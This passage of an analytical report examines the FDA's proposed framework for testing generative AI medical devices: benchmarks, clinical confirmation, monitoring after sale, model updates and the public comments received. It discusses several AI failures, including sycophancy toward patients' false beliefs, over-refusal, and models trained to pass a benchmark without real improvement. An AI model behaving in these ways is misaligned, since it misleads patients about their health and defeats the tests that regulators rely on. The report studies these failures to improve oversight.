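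The FDA lists other weaknesses of public tests: the questions may have leaked into a model's training data, the best models may all score near the maximum, and the cases may not represent real patients. The agency therefore asks whether qualified outside bodies could keep secret test sets, mark answers or run some of the tests. Wilson Sonsini notes that the agency mentions two of its existing programmes as possible precedents, one that accredits testing laboratories and one that qualifies tools for evaluating devices.

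A shared test would stop companies from getting a low sycophancy rate by choosing easy questions. But they might train their models to pass it without improving the models elsewhere.

Deciding what counts as passing is harder. Lenz notes that a device maker normally derives its acceptance criteria from the product's design requirements, and that the FDA does not explain how to write these requirements for software with such varied output. She thinks this question should arguably have come first. Writing the requirements would be especially difficult for a general-purpose assistant, which is meant to help with roughly anything.

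### Confirming the results in clinical use

A device might pass every benchmark and still fail with real patients, so the FDA adds a stage it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation, in which the device answers past messages or records from real patients, with some synthetic cases if there are too few real ones.
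2. Shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care but nobody uses its outputs.
3. Standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The agency does not think every device would need a prospective study.

Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment work better for software that reads scans than for software that holds conversations. If the assistant asks the woman when her shaking began, the record used in a retrospective evaluation may not contain the answer. In shadow deployment, she never sees the question, so she can't answer it. These methods can test an assistant's first reply to a realistic message, but little of the conversation that follows.

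Actors can answer questions, which makes them more useful here. But a trained actor knows which symptoms matter in the case she is playing and follows a script for when to reveal them. A study of people using the assistant for themselves, like the Oxford study, is much more likely to show what patients leave out and which advice they miss, but the FDA might not require one.

The FDA also invites the use of "virtual patient avatars" for benchmarking and asks how makers should account for the difference between synthetic and real data. In the Oxford result, simulated participants did far better than real ones, which suggests that the difference can be large.

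The FDA also hasn't settled what standard a device has to beat. It mentions a clinical reference standard, a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and a median clinician in practice. It also asks whether to compare a device with what would happen without it, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. That comparison would favour general-purpose assistants, since many people consult them when they can't easily see a doctor. It is fair for those people, but not for someone who would otherwise have called an ambulance.

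Sample size is another open question. Suppose a regulator wants reasonable confidence that an assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. The assistant would need to handle about 300 emergencies without missing any, because a device with a true miss rate of 1% would have only about a 5% chance of doing that. If 2% of users have an emergency, a study of ordinary use would need about 15,000 people to include 300 emergencies. A benchmark can include that many by design. The rarest dangers will therefore probably have to be tested with benchmarks, and the more realistic studies reserved for common mistakes.

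### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA is considering whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring:

- repeating the benchmarks on a schedule, and after events such as a change of model
- having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations
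- looking for a decline in performance as users, data or components change.

It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and how to evaluate those systems.

Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper, and its founder proposed a similar trade to the FDA's advisory committee in 2024. The firm argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody predicted, and it continues for as long as people use the product. Innolitics would benefit commercially from such a policy, but the argument is sound for software that changes several times a year.

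Relying on monitoring means that patients are exposed to a failure before anyone detects it, and rare failures may take a long time to detect. If clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a month and 2% involve an emergency, they will see about 20 emergencies. If the share of emergencies the device misses rose from 5% to 15%, they would see about three misses instead of one, which could easily be chance. The maker would therefore have to select risky conversations for review instead of relying on a random sample. Reviewers also see only the conversation, so they may not learn whether the user went to hospital.

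Lenz doubts that the agency would accept the trade in practice. Existing FDA guidance allows data collected after a device goes on sale to settle some remaining questions about its effectiveness, but in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to rely on this.

For ChatGPT, monitoring would add evidence without replacing a premarket study, because hundreds of millions of people already use it for health questions without any device review. But the FDA could require monitoring only if it treated the relevant functions as devices.

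### Model updates and voluntary files

The FDA proposes using the original benchmark results as a baseline for checking updates, including those that a foundation model's developer makes without telling the device maker. The maker would repeat the tests after a change to the model, the instructions or the filters. Predetermined change control plans like UpDoc's could allow some updates without a new application, though a maker may struggle to specify changes to a generative model in advance.

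Rerunning the ten elements after sale will probably not reveal a failure they missed before sale, because the baseline covers only what was measured then. For example, rerunning OpenAI's standard tests would have revealed little about the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Makers also may not know when to rerun the tests. Innolitics has suggested repeating a fixed set of tests every night, so that a sudden change in the results would reveal an unannounced update. This is cheap compared with a clinical study and seems well worth doing. However, a small fixed set could miss a change in behaviour that appears only after 50 messages.

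To give reviewers more information about these models, the FDA suggests voluntary Foundation Model Device Master Files. A developer such as OpenAI or Google would send the agency confidential details, including:

- the model's architecture and the origins of its training data
- known failures, safeguards and health benchmark results, including results for different groups of patients
- commitments to announce updates.

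With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

This could spare many small companies from describing a model they know little about. But model developers have little reason to take part, and the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". A developer might take part to attract medical customers. Patients and doctors could not read the file, so it would not help them judge a product.

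### Would the tests find the known failures?

The next table compares the failures found in earlier experiments and incidents with the elements as Innolitics summarises them.

| Failure | Closest test | Covered? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | S.1 | Yes | No pass mark, and an overall score could hide missed emergencies |
| Over-triage | S.1 | Yes | No agreed balance against under-triage |
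| Sycophancy | S.1 for over-reassurance, S.2 for manipulation | Partly | No listed test of whether a correct answer survives a patient's objections |
| False confidence | S.3 | Yes | Unclear whether it measures how certain an answer sounds to a patient |
| Drift in long conversations | R.1 and S.2 | Partly | No stated length, and no mention of danger signs spread over several chats |
| Over-refusal | S.2 | Yes, for a narrow device | A general-purpose assistant has no clear scope to compare refusals with |
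| User misunderstanding | E.4 and clinical confirmation | Partly | Few methods observe what real users do, and the FDA may not require them |
| Silent model updates | Repeated benchmarking after sale | Partly | The maker may not know that the model has changed |

This is much better coverage than any existing requirement. S.1 would test for both kinds of triage error and for over-reassurance, which an exam score does not measure.

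The gap in testing for sycophancy is the easiest to close. The FDA could expand S.1 or R.1 to include a test in which the user repeatedly objects to what the device says, without creating an eleventh element. As the elements stand, a maker could test S.1 with patients who play down their symptoms but never argue, and S.2 with users who try to trick the device. Both tests might leave out a worried patient who sincerely believes something false.

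User misunderstanding is harder to address because it depends partly on the user. Evaluators can use E.4 to check whether an answer is in plain language, and a reviewer can judge whether it is easy to follow. Neither shows that the woman will remember to call her pharmacist, or that she will choose that advice from a list of five suggestions. The FDA notes that it may sometimes be right to evaluate the human and the AI together. That should probably be the normal approach for consumer products.

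The value of testing long conversations depends largely on how long they are. A company could satisfy R.1 with conversations of 20 messages, but the families suing OpenAI describe use over months.

### The tests may never reach a general-purpose assistant

All of this applies only to functions that are already medical devices. According to Covington, the FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now appearing in health care may fall outside the focus of its device oversight. The agency does not say which functions are devices or which would receive enforcement discretion. It also does not explain how positions on the grid correspond to Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each position would require.

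Once a function is a device, "talk to your doctor" does not lower its risk. But a statement that a product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" can help keep it from counting as a device. The FDA can disregard that statement, as it did with WHOOP, but it has not publicly done so with an AI assistant. A company that wants to avoid the ten elements therefore has more reason to keep its disclaimer than to improve its test results.

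Lawyers differ on how much the paper reveals about the boundary. Wilson Sonsini notes that the grid is not meant to establish whether something is a device, but thinks it probably gives some insight into where the FDA might use enforcement discretion. Crowell & Moring goes further, advising companies that have classed their tools as outside FDA jurisdiction to reconsider, especially if the tools give patients health information described as educational. That advice is prudent for a cautious client, but it is weak evidence that the FDA's position has changed, since the agency expressly says it is not changing policy.

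Even if the FDA called a general-purpose assistant a device, the assistant would be hard to fit into the framework. The maker selects the relevant elements based on the device's intended use, and S.2 tests whether the device stays within that use. For an assistant that will discuss any illness, nearly every element applies to nearly every branch of medicine. The FDA could start with one function, such as explaining lab results in ChatGPT Health, and test whether the assistant goes beyond it to give treatment advice.

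The tests might still influence assistants indirectly. An outside body that kept a common exam could run it on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and publish the scores, whether or not the assistants counted as medical devices. It would need money and access to the consumer products, but no decision about their intended use.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice on how to proceed, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and medical technology firms took part.

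The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation model developers and health systems, set out its position in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes but wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device before applying them. It does not want the grid to become a new classification system that automatically determines a product's route to market.

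The Chamber also finds the line between informing and directing unclear. It accepts the FDA's point about "talk to your doctor", but says companies also need positive criteria and worked examples. Without them, two companies might place similar products in different categories. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. Both criticisms seem right, and the incentive to give vague answers is an example of the second.

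The Chamber's argument about patients is less convincing for general-purpose assistants. The Chamber objects to treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it, and says what matters is whether adequate safeguards exist before the output affects a clinical decision. It contrasts a tool that raises topics for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a drug immediately. That distinction is reasonable for two narrow tools, but ChatGPT can do both. Often no professional sees the answer before the user acts on it, so the Chamber's own test would also place many of ChatGPT's answers at higher risk.

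The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", because it could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate. The ten elements already include these tasks, so the practical difference may be small. The objection is stronger for an assistant, since the public could easily take "passed the FDA's competency assessment" to mean the assistant is as good as a doctor at everything.

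In November 2025, CTA, a trade association for technology companies, told the FDA that its members were unsure where wellness tools end and medical software begins. The discussion paper does not resolve that uncertainty.

Provider groups want the companies that make generative AI devices to be held accountable for their safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Hospital Association filed its recommendations on the final day (AHA News, 2026, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*). In a letter the previous December, it had asked for risk-based standards, aimed at vendors and developers, for evaluating AI devices after deployment (AHA, 2025). Hospitals have an interest in shifting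 this work to suppliers, but a small hospital can't test a foundation model by itself.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has addressed the threshold problem more directly, though in letters to Congress, not in response to this paper. Medical Economics reports that the AMA wants the law to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, with FDA review for tools that do. The AMA argues that a disclaimer alone should not exempt a tool from review, and that existing frameworks cannot deal with a chatbot that moves from casual conversation to something like therapy in one session. Its proposal would cover general-purpose assistants, which the FDA's paper may not, but would face the same problem of definition as the state bans on AI therapy.

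Patients' views are clearest from an earlier FDA consultation, in 2025, on how AI devices perform in real use. MedTech Dive reports that patients asked for stronger reporting of problems after sale, while medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for that reporting. Device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules and opposed requiring monitoring for every product. If those positions still hold, it will be difficult to negotiate a trade of less evidence before sale for more monitoring afterwards, because companies would welcome the lighter review more than the extra monitoring.

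### Does the FDA have the authority?

The FDA leaves open whether it could adopt these ideas under current law. Lenz thinks most of the proposals for design and testing before sale fit existing processes. She sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. Monitoring may not fit existing processes as well, because current quality rules require a maker to verify a device again when it changes the design, but a generative device's performance may decline without any deliberate change. Lenz thinks the ideas for controls after sale may need new legal authority.

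Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and worry about confusion between regulators. An FDA assessment that resembles a medical licence could overlap with the states' role in licensing doctors, and a state might still object to a device that had passed it. The FDA can reply that it is borrowing a testing method and would still authorise a product only for its intended use. That reply is persuasive for a device like UpDoc, but less so for software intended to do most of what a family doctor does.

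The FDA may not wait for all these questions to be settled. Covington notes that the agency accepted the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, years before Congress expressly authorised them. It could try out parts of the competency approach in the same way, by agreeing on tests with individual companies. The first applicants would help to set the standard for later ones. If the FDA's published summaries remained as brief as UpDoc's, outsiders would struggle to find out what that standard was.
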